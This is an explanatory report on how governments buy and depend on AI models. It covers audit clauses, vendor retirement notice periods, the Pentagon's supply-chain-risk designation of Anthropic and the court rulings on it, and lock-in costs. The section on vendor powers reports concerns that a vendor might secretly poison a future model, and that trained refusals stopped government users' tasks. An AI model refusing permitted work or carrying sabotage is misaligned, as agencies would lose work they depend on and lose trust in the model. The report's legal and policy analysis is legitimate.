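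These methods are not foolproof. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal data would allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights, so a company needs a way to challenge particular requests. But they point out that employees, whom rivals regularly recruit, may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already work with highly sensitive information under confidentiality rules. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to restrict copying and limit the number of deep audits, but a much weaker reason to refuse an agency the logs of its own claims, which contain no weights.

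ACT, which represents small and medium-sized software companies, raised a different objection. It argued that under the June draft a contractor could not check whether its model was performing as the government expected, because it would learn the test method only once the government was pursuing termination. The draft also set no minimum time for fixing a failure. ACT predicted that contractors would raise prices to cover the risk or stay out of the market, and that companies without large legal departments would suffer most.

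GSA partly answered this by weakening the neutrality requirement and limiting several duties to reasonable or best efforts. It also capped the decommissioning costs a contractor might owe after termination. But even best efforts take staff time to carry out and document. A vendor could reduce this work by commissioning one good audit and letting every integrator that uses its model rely on the report, much as agencies share FedRAMP assessments. Each integrator would then have to test only its own instructions, tools and routing.

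### Political use of bias tests

The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" could give officials a pretext for punishing a company they dislike. Will quotes Corynne McSherry, who worries that officials might use the phrase to label certain content ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. ACT warned that under the June draft, test methods could change with a new administration or because an official was unhappy with how a company had negotiated. It cited the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that the risk was real.

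Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought GSA's cuts left less opportunity for "political weaponization" than the earlier drafts had. But the cuts did not add an objective test. Commenters at the July session complained about the lack of one and suggested tying the requirements to published standards from the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government can also suspend use of a model at any time, so a vendor that disputes a test result might lose the work long before anyone reviews the test method.

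ACT accepted that the government needs to keep its exact questions secret. It asked the government to give a high-level description of its objective benchmarks at signing, not to change them later, and to allow a reasonable period to fix any failure. This would work well for the benefits agency. It could announce that it will submit pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's political party membership, and that it will treat a difference of more than two percentage points in the rate of fraud flags as a failure. The claims would stay secret. An official who wanted to punish the vendor would then have to produce a measured difference, and an outside reviewer could check it by running the same pairs again.

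## Model retirement and the time allowed to replace a model

An agency can test a model or rerun a disputed case on it only while some company still runs the model. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring claude-sonnet-4-5 on its own platforms on November 30, 2026. Requests for the model there now return an error.

### Why vendors retire models

A running model occupies expensive chips even when no one is using it. Suppose one copy needs eight chips and can handle 1,000 requests a minute. If most customers move to a newer model and only 20 requests a minute remain, the vendor still needs all eight chips, so each request costs 50 times as much to serve. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the page that lists its retirement dates, says the company retires models to free capacity for new ones. In a November 2025 statement, Anthropic added that the cost and complexity of keeping models available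 grow roughly in line with the number it serves.

In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum, OpenAI gave two other reasons for a round of retirements in 2026: better reliability and a simpler choice of models. A vendor that discovers a serious safety weakness in an old model may also find it easier to withdraw the model than to build new filters for it. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it.

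Retirement also creates safety risks, as Anthropic acknowledges. For the benefits agency, the main risk is having to replace a model it has tested for a year with one it has barely tested.

### What stops working

The simplest failure is that requests to a retired model stop working. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the workflow automation company Make, warned that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. A contractor can switch models by changing one model name, but the new model may reject the old settings. Newer Claude models, for example, return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. If the benefits agency's contractor had set the temperature to zero to make sorting more consistent, it would have to remove the setting and test how much the answers now vary.

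Retirement is a bigger problem for agencies that fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. It's also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers can't start new training there after January 6, 2027. An agency that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on past claims would lose its version on January 14, eight days after losing the usual way to train a replacement.

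Vendors can also shut down testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on November 30, the day claude-sonnet-4-5 was retired, and Zava points out that access to a successor is less useful to a team that must rebuild its testing tools at the same time. An agency can avoid having to rebuild them by keeping its regression suite in files that work with any vendor's model.

Retirement also affects appeals. If a claimant appeals in January 2027 over a claim the model sorted in October, the agency can consult its logs but can't rerun the claim on the retired model. It should run any comparisons it needs for open disputes before the retirement date.

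Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. But to sort a claim with stored weights, someone would have to load them onto chips, run compatible software and filters around them, and keep the system secure. The commitment doesn't entitle a customer to any of that, though Anthropic could bring a model back for an important investigation if it chose to. Whether an agency can obtain its own copy of the weights is a separate question.

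### Published notice periods

The table gives each service's general policy. The Google, Microsoft and Amazon rows describe policies from about the start of 2026, and any of the three can set a different date for a particular model.

| Service | Notice before retirement | How long a model lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platforms | At least 60 days for publicly released models | At least a year from release; 12 to 14 months for the 2025 models retired so far |
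| OpenAI's programming interface | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized ones, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | No stated minimum; GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months |
| Google Cloud | An earliest retirement date, published for each stable version | Usually about a year from release |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud | At least 60 days for generally available models | Usually at least a year from release |
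| Amazon Bedrock | At least 6 months, of which the last 3 may cost more | At least a year from launch |

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives government customers more time to replace a model than other customers get. Cloud providers can set separate retirement dates for their government regions, so an agency should ask for the date in the region it uses.

Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Since December 2025, every notice for a publicly released model has been 60 to 62 days, close to the minimum. An agency that had planned for six months would have had about a third of that time to replace its model.

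OpenAI has apparently given less notice than its policy promises. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. Both appear to be generally available models, for which the policy promises six months' notice, and a customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the notice was too short. The announcement doesn't explain the difference. An agency that wants six months' notice should write that period into its order instead of relying on the vendor's web page.

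A company that hosts or resells a model can stop offering it before the vendor does. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 1, three months before Anthropic retired it. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from the German model reseller T-Systems, shows a retirement date of November 30, 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, when the model would be five months old. Anthropic had promised to keep it until at least June 30, 2027.

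A model can also stay available longer on another company's platform than on the developer's own service. Heroku, a service for hosting software, kept Claude Sonnet 4 until October 7, nearly four months after Anthropic stopped serving it. According to the accepted answer to a customer's question on Microsoft's support forum (Patel, 2026), GPT-4o's retirement date on Azure was March 31, although the model left ChatGPT in February. Microsoft also warns that some models are retired without a deprecation period first.

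Ready-made chat products usually change fastest. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, but developers can use it through the API until April 2027. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customized versions of ChatGPT for seven weeks after it was removed from the main product. A caseworker who uses ChatGPT and a contractor who builds on the same model may therefore face retirement dates about a year apart.

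### The GSA evaluation window

An evaluation window is a period when the old model and its successor are both available, so an agency can send the same claims to each. The GSA clause requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to provide one before it discontinues or replaces a model. The window must last at least 30 calendar days for a major new version and 15 for a minor one, and the contractor must also supply the successor's documentation.

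GSA's revisions left the requirement almost unchanged. PilieroMazza described the June version as far less burdensome than the one before it, but GSA's March draft already had the same two periods and the same "reasonable" qualifier, and it also left "major" and "minor" undefined. Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a change is major for a particular agency, because a vendor chooses them for all its customers. A move from version 4.5 to 4.6 could affect handwritten claims more than a move from 4 to 5. The benefits agency could avoid arguing over the distinction by asking for 30 days in every case.

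The final clause makes an exception that the March draft lacked. When a third party controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the third party's notice within five business days of receiving it and then make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Contractors had asked for this kind of relief. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a model provider refuses to cooperate or to change its standard terms.

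The exception is fair to integrators, which can't postpone a vendor's retirement date. But this is true of nearly every integrator, so the 30-day window mostly affects vendors that sell to the government directly, and they usually give at least 60 days' notice already. The clause is most useful when a vendor announces a retirement before the successor is ready for testing, because the old model would then have to remain available until the agency had compared the two.

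The five-day deadline also depends on the contractor receiving a notice. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the relevant dates themselves. A contractor using a cloud platform could therefore miss the announcement and argue that it never received notice. An agency can prevent this by requiring the contractor to check the published lists every week and treating publication as receipt of notice. OpenAI makes checking easier by including each model's shutdown date in the model information that software can request.

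### A timetable for the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency's sorting system ran on claude-sonnet-4-5 and its contract included the final GSA clause. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on Wednesday, September 30. The recommended replacement, claude-sonnet-5-5, seems to have come out two days earlier, so nobody at the agency would have tested it.

Only the first period in the timetable below comes from the clause. The others, in calendar days, are assumptions for an agency that already has a regression suite and staff to run it.

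| Step | Time allowed | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor passes on the notice | 5 business days | October 7 |
| Contractor connects the new model and removes settings it rejects | 5 days | October 12 |
| Agency runs past claims through both models; caseworkers review the differences | 10 days | October 22 |
| Contractor rewrites the instructions and fixes faults | 14 days | November 5 |
| Agency tests again | 7 days | November 12 |
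| Program and security officials approve the change | 14 days | November 26 |
| Contractor moves claims to the new model in stages | 14 days | December 10 |

The agency finishes ten days late. On November 30 it is four days into the rollout, and most claims still go to the old model, which is about to be shut off. The agency could move all the remaining claims at once, but any fault the tests missed would then affect 20,000 claims a week instead of a small first batch. It could also sort claims by hand until December 10, if it still had enough staff who knew how to do it.

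This schedule assumes that the new model works after one round of repairs. If it still reads handwriting badly, the agency has to start again with another model, and a second round of testing and repair would push the finish to January 10. Each additional company that has to pass on the notice can also add delay. If a reseller took five business days to pass it to the contractor, the agency would hear about it on October 15, with a federal holiday accounting for part of the delay.

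The GSA clause's minimum periods look short next to this timetable. A 15-day window starting on October 7 would end on October 22, just as the agency got its first test results. A 30-day window would end on November 6, after the repairs but before anyone had tested them. Either window helps an agency decide whether a successor is acceptable, but if it isn't, the agency needs the old model for longer.

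The agency could have started much earlier. Anthropic's list had shown for months that it might retire claude-sonnet-4-5 as soon as September 29, 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5 had been available since June 30. If the agency had begun testing Sonnet 5 that day, it would have finished the same steps on September 2, four weeks before the retirement notice arrived. But it would then have to switch models again sooner, because Anthropic guarantees Sonnet 5 only until June 30, 2027, and Sonnet 5.5 until September 28, 2027.

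If an agency's models each last a year, and each move takes 64 days once the agency knows about the retirement, it spends about a sixth of its time changing models. It should budget for that as routine maintenance. A sensible target for a contract would be 120 days of access to both the old model and its successor. The 120 days should start when the successor becomes available in the agency's approved region, because an agency that can't send claimants' records to the commercial service can't use a model available only there.

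### Fielding new models within 30 days

The Defense Department wants to move much faster, and Hegseth's memorandum sets a 30-day goal. The department's chief digital and AI office must arrange deliveries with vendors to meet that goal and make this speed a primary criterion for buying models. If the benefits agency had been under the same rule, its deadline for Sonnet 5.5 would have been October 28, in the middle of the repairs.

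There are good reasons for the target. The newest models are often much better, and a rival military may have similar ones. Old models may also be easier to trick with hidden instructions. Approving new models within 30 days would also shorten a department's wait for a successor, which is one of the delays that an evaluation window can't fix.

Retiring an old model as soon as a new one is deployed is risky. A military office can offer staff the new model in the first month and keep a tested workflow on the old version until the new one has passed the same tests. The memorandum's deadline doesn't forbid this, but it rewards vendors for delivering quickly. Keeping an old model available also uses chips that the vendor would like to use for the next release. A unit that wants both speed and stability will probably have to pay to keep both models available during the transition.

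### Paying to keep an old product

Governments have bought extra time for old software before. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows XP in April 2014, after more than 12 years. The British government paid about £5.5 million for another year of security updates to XP and two other old products across the whole public sector, but did not renew this central deal. In 2015 the US Navy, which still had roughly 100,000 computers running XP, signed a support contract for $9.1 million that could grow to about $31 million by 2017.

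These deals gave agencies time at a known price, and the British one spread the cost across many agencies. They also made it easier to put off replacing Windows XP, since the Navy was still paying more than a year after support ended. Unlike a hosted model, the Navy's computers would have kept running without the contract, though with growing security risks.

Some AI services now sell something similar. Amazon's policy allows a higher price during a model's last months. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity (chips reserved for their use) after a model's shutdown date, but it publishes no price. As a rough illustration, if each copy of the benefits agency's model needs eight chips at $3 per chip per hour, and the agency wants a second copy as a spare, two months would cost about $70,000 and a year about $420,000, or 40 cents per claim, before the vendor's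 staff costs and profit. A year would be hard to justify if a better model is available, but two months could be good value if the alternative is sorting more than 170,000 claims by hand.

Dedicated capacity would cost less per claim if several agencies shared it. GSA could negotiate the option for all of them through OneGov before any of their models is due for retirement.

The military has long experience with systems that stay in use after their parts are discontinued. An aircraft may fly for 40 years with electronic parts that manufacturers stop making after a few. An industry standard for electronic components calls for giving buyers at least six months from the discontinuation notice to place last orders, and at least twelve months from the notice to receive last deliveries. Military buyers can use that time to stock enough parts for the aircraft's remaining life.

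The Defense Department's guidebook on obsolete parts put the average cost of such a purchase at about $5,000 in the mid-2010s, against about $1.1 million for redesigning the assembly around a missing part and $10 million for replacing a complex system. An agency can't stockpile a rented model, so it is more likely to face the expensive options. It can, however, copy the department's practice of tracking when each part is likely to become unavailable. Zava recommends listing every model that an organization's contracts and software depend on, with its retirement date and any right to test a successor. The benefits agency should include models that its contractor uses internally, such as a small one that reads dates from scanned forms, because the sorting system could fail just as completely when one of those is retired.

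## Loss of access through a dispute or a government order

An agency can also lose a model that its vendor is still running and willing to sell. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company and the Defense Department failed to agree on what the military could use Claude for. By the end of the next week, Claude was gone from the Treasury Department's systems.

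### From contract to ban

The Defense Department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defense and intelligence agencies could run Claude on a network cleared for secret data. The government later gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and the company received its defense award in July 2025.

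By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defense work allowed the military to use Claude for the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", which Secretary Hegseth made standard policy in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

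Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later described two incidents that had worried him. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to one of the department's software suppliers questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use. Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use.

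On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from specified government systems on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Whom it covered | Time allowed |
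|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's order on social media | Every federal agency | None for most; six months for agencies "like the Department of War" |
| February 27 | Hegseth's order on social media | Any company doing business with the military, which could no longer do business with Anthropic | None, but Anthropic was to serve the department for up to six months |
| March 3 | Designations under two statutes | Defense Department purchases and subcontracts | None |
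| March 5 | Memorandum from the department's chief information officer | Department systems and defense contracts | 180 days, until September 1 |

### What agencies and contractors had to replace

Most civilian agencies acted within days. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

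If the benefits agency had been using Claude and had stopped on February 27, the 64-day move in the previous timetable would have ended on May 2. By then its staff would have had about 183,000 claims to sort by hand. A six-month phase-out would have left enough time to repeat the move almost twice if the first replacement failed.

Courts could restore access only after some harm had occurred. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the orders on March 26, 27 days after they began. Even if the benefits agency had switched back that day, about 77,000 claims would have arrived during the interruption. The injunction also neither required the Defense Department to use Claude nor stopped it from lawfully moving to another vendor.

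Contractors had trouble working out what the ban covered. Hegseth's post barred them from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The Justice Department later gave a much narrower account in court, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In that account, the designation Lin was reviewing applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific defense effort. The account also allowed a contractor to keep using Claude for other customers, or under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

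A company that relied on the post might therefore have replaced far more than the designation required. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had been terminated and their work disrupted, and that some members needed to re-engineer their products for the government.

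The court record contains better figures for Anthropic's losses than for its customers' costs. Anthropic expected the full ban to cut its revenue from defense-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Neither figure includes agencies' and contractors' costs from testing, new authorizations and lost work. The sources also disagree about whether the department canceled its own contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that it did, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

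The department's six months of continued service depended heavily on the vendor's cooperation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. A civilian agency can't count on a willing vendor or a presidential threat, so it needs a transition period in its own contract.

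### The August ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that both social media orders and one of the two designations were unlawful. That designation relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect national security systems. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and insisting on a contract term did not make it an adversary.

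The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17, but a second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government said remote access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

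Lin rejected that argument too, because the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a problem.

She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The statute allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

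The government's other actions weakened its claim that it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

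Section 3252 also lets the department limit what it discloses about an exclusion. When the department does so, the statute restricts court review. Lawfare argued that this restriction might cover only the decision to withhold information. Its scope mattered less here because the government filed its whole record publicly.

Judge Lin considered the department free to choose another vendor, and her ruling did not give Anthropic a right to the department's business. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again through GSA.

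### The September ruling for the government

The other designation relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. A supplier can challenge a designation under that section only in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The department could therefore keep excluding Claude even while Lin's injunction was in force.

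On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court explained that the statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the department's conclusion that Claude posed this risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

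The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority defined it as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something. This definition does not require a bad motive, and the majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

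Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, along with the law's history, as describing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading treats a contractor as certain to manipulate, not just as a risk, if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

The majority's reading is easier to defend under § 4713 than it would be under § 3252, because the 2018 law refers to "any person" and the older one to "an adversary". But Henderson identified a serious problem. Every vendor controls its model's design, and nearly every vendor trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to meet the definition, it covers almost every vendor. The main protection left is that an agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures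 are not reasonably available, but courts are reluctant to second-guess such findings on national security.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department kept buying and negotiating until the company refused the contract term. Judge Lin answered a similar argument by noting that Anthropic's restrictions had also existed for two years without causing concern. She relied on the memorandum's complaints about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

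The majority's timeline explains well why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and private companies. The challenge to those orders, however, was before Lin, not the appeals court. Henderson did not address the free-speech question because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

The majority found that the department gave sufficient notice by promptly explaining the exclusion and then letting Anthropic contest it. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows delayed notice when there is an urgent security need. British law gives suppliers more warning. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a minister who wants to put a supplier on the national debarment list must normally notify the supplier and then wait eight working days, which gives it time to ask a court to intervene.

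On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

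### Four kinds of vendor power

The two courts had partly different concerns. A vendor might control a running copy of a model from outside, alter the next version, train a model to refuse, or forbid a use through the contract. An agency needs a different contract term for each.

| Vendor power | How the courts treated it | Contract term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a running copy | Lin found no evidence of it, and the government dropped the claim | No vendor access to the deployed copy, with network logs the agency can check |
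| Changing a future version | Lin thought testing and control over deployment were enough; the majority accepted a risk that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design | No replacement until the agency has tested and accepted it |
| Training the model to refuse | Central to the majority's decision; Lin treated the known refusals as a problem with the commercial edition that Anthropic had worked to fix | Disclosure of trained restrictions, tests on real tasks, and a deadline for supplying a model that works |
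| Forbidding a use in the contract | The majority saw a source of uncertainty during operations; Lin saw an open negotiating position | Precise definitions, agreed exceptions, and continued service during a dispute |

Trained refusals are the hardest to manage by contract. Anthropic can easily disclose that Claude won't help build biological weapons, but the D.C. Circuit noted that the company also trains Claude on general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Nobody can list in advance every request a model might refuse because of such principles.

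Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it. If a military unit tries 1,000 typical requests and the model refuses none, the unit can be 95 percent confident only that the true refusal rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent. At 5,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 15 refusals. An emergency is also likely to produce requests unlike those in the test. If a refusal comes from the model's weights, a permanent fix may require a new model, so the unit needs another way to finish the task immediately.

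Other companies' models have this problem too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude with another company's model would remove Anthropic's restrictions, but the department would still have to test the new model for refusals and errors.

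Contractual limits are easier to improve because changing them doesn't require retraining a model. The parties could work through likely cases before signing, rather than leave officials to resolve an unclear limit by calling the vendor during an operation. They could also name the official who decides in an emergency and let the use continue while they resolve any dispute over it. GSA's standard commercial clause already requires a supplier to keep performing during a dispute, and a defense contract could include the same requirement.

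None of these terms would have stopped Trump's order, because the customer's own government issued it. An agency can still ask its integrator to keep a second, already authorized model ready. The contract should also specify who pays for switching models when the government orders it, because an integrator that has to pay has a reason to delay.

### Who should set limits on use

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. The appeals court majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to "balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

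There is also a practical argument. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute think tank and filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

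Anthropic said it set the limit on autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could have grave consequences. It said the limit on surveillance was needed because AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and told Michael that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. A company also has an ordinary interest in choosing what it sells, and the department had other vendors.

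Anthropic's argument about reliability is easier to settle with evidence than its argument about surveillance. The vendor knows most about how its model fails, but the buyer can check the vendor's claim in trials, and the reliability limit can change as models improve. The surveillance limit concerns citizens' rights, on which an AI company has no special authority, and the agency that wants to do the surveillance is not a neutral judge. Congress could set a rule that binds the military whichever model it buys, whereas Anthropic's restriction stops applying when the department changes supplier.

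### Governments that depend on foreign vendors

A foreign government can lose a service without a dispute with its vendor. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to someone under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

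Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft did not dispute that Khan lost his account, but it left unclear whether the company or the court made the final decision. That October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

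An ordinary continuity clause gives little protection against an order from the vendor's own government, because the vendor can't promise to break the law. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would write a commitment into its contracts with European governments to fight in court any order to suspend their cloud services. It also planned to name European partners that could keep operations going, and to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland. A court challenge could delay a suspension, but Microsoft would have to comply if it lost. A frontier model from another company would need its own arrangement, since a backup of Microsoft's cloud code does not give anyone a right to run OpenAI's weights.

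European governments have responded with sovereignty requirements, which try to keep foreign governments and companies from controlling a service. One of the strictest, France's SecNumCloud security qualification for cloud providers, requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and caps non-European shareholdings at 24 percent for one owner and 39 percent in total. Storing data in Europe is not enough, because American law can compel an American company to hand over data it controls abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee such data would never go to American authorities, though he said this had not happened.

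In October 2025 the European Commission published a broader method for scoring cloud services, which it used in a tender worth up to €180 million. The method rates providers from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty) on each of eight objectives, including legal control, data and AI, and supply chains. Buyers can set a minimum level for each. The supply chain counts most toward the overall score, which is sensible because a European company can own the data center and still depend on an American supplier for the software.

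S3NS, for example, is a French company, controlled by the defense group Thales, that runs Google's cloud software. If Google had to stop supplying it, S3NS could probably keep its existing systems running for a while, but without Google's updates. Access to a closed AI model may end sooner. If a French benefits agency sent claims through a French cloud to a model on an American vendor's servers, it would lose the model as soon as the vendor cut the connection. French ownership of the cloud would help only if the cloud provider also had the model's weights and permission to run them.

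Governments can restrict access to the weights too. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule did not cover ordinary use over the internet, but it could have prevented a foreign agency from getting a local copy, which is the best protection against losing online access.

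Vendors also choose their customers by nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by organizations in countries where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking abilities, though Britain's testing institute had access. A limited release can leave a government without a model whose abilities attackers may soon match, though it doesn't cut off a service the government already uses. A foreign buyer could ask for access to new models on the same terms as the vendor's other government customers, but it should expect an exception for export controls and sanctions.

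## How lock-in builds up

An agency may be legally free to buy another vendor's model but stay with its current one because switching would cost too much. This dependence, called lock-in, builds up through ordinary work, even without a dispute or government order. A contractor tunes instructions to one model, security staff approve one service, and caseworkers get used to one tool.

### What leaving would cost

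Suppose the benefits agency has added a search tool that finds the rule relevant to each claim, and its 500 caseworkers use the same vendor's chat product. The table uses assumed amounts to break down what the agency might spend to move everything to another vendor.

| Part of the switching cost | What the agency must redo | Assumed cost | Peculiar to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and workflows | Rewrite them for the new model and retest on past claims | $900,000 | Yes |
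| Fine-tuned model | Train a new one on the agency's examples | $250,000 | Yes |
| Search index | Convert every document again and retest the search | $100,000 | Yes |
| Agent tools | Reconnect the model to case files and databases | $350,000 | Partly |
| Security authorization | Document, assess and approve the new service | $500,000 | No |
| Staff habits | Retrain 500 people for 20 hours each, at $60 an hour | $600,000 | Mostly no |
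| Bundled software | Replace features and discounts tied to the old vendor | $300,000 | No |
| Total | | $3,000,000 | |

Instructions are the largest item because they contain months of small corrections for one model's mistakes. In a 2023 study, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. Sclar's team tested models that are now old and small, so frontier models may vary much less, but a contractor still has to test whether its instructions work on a new model.

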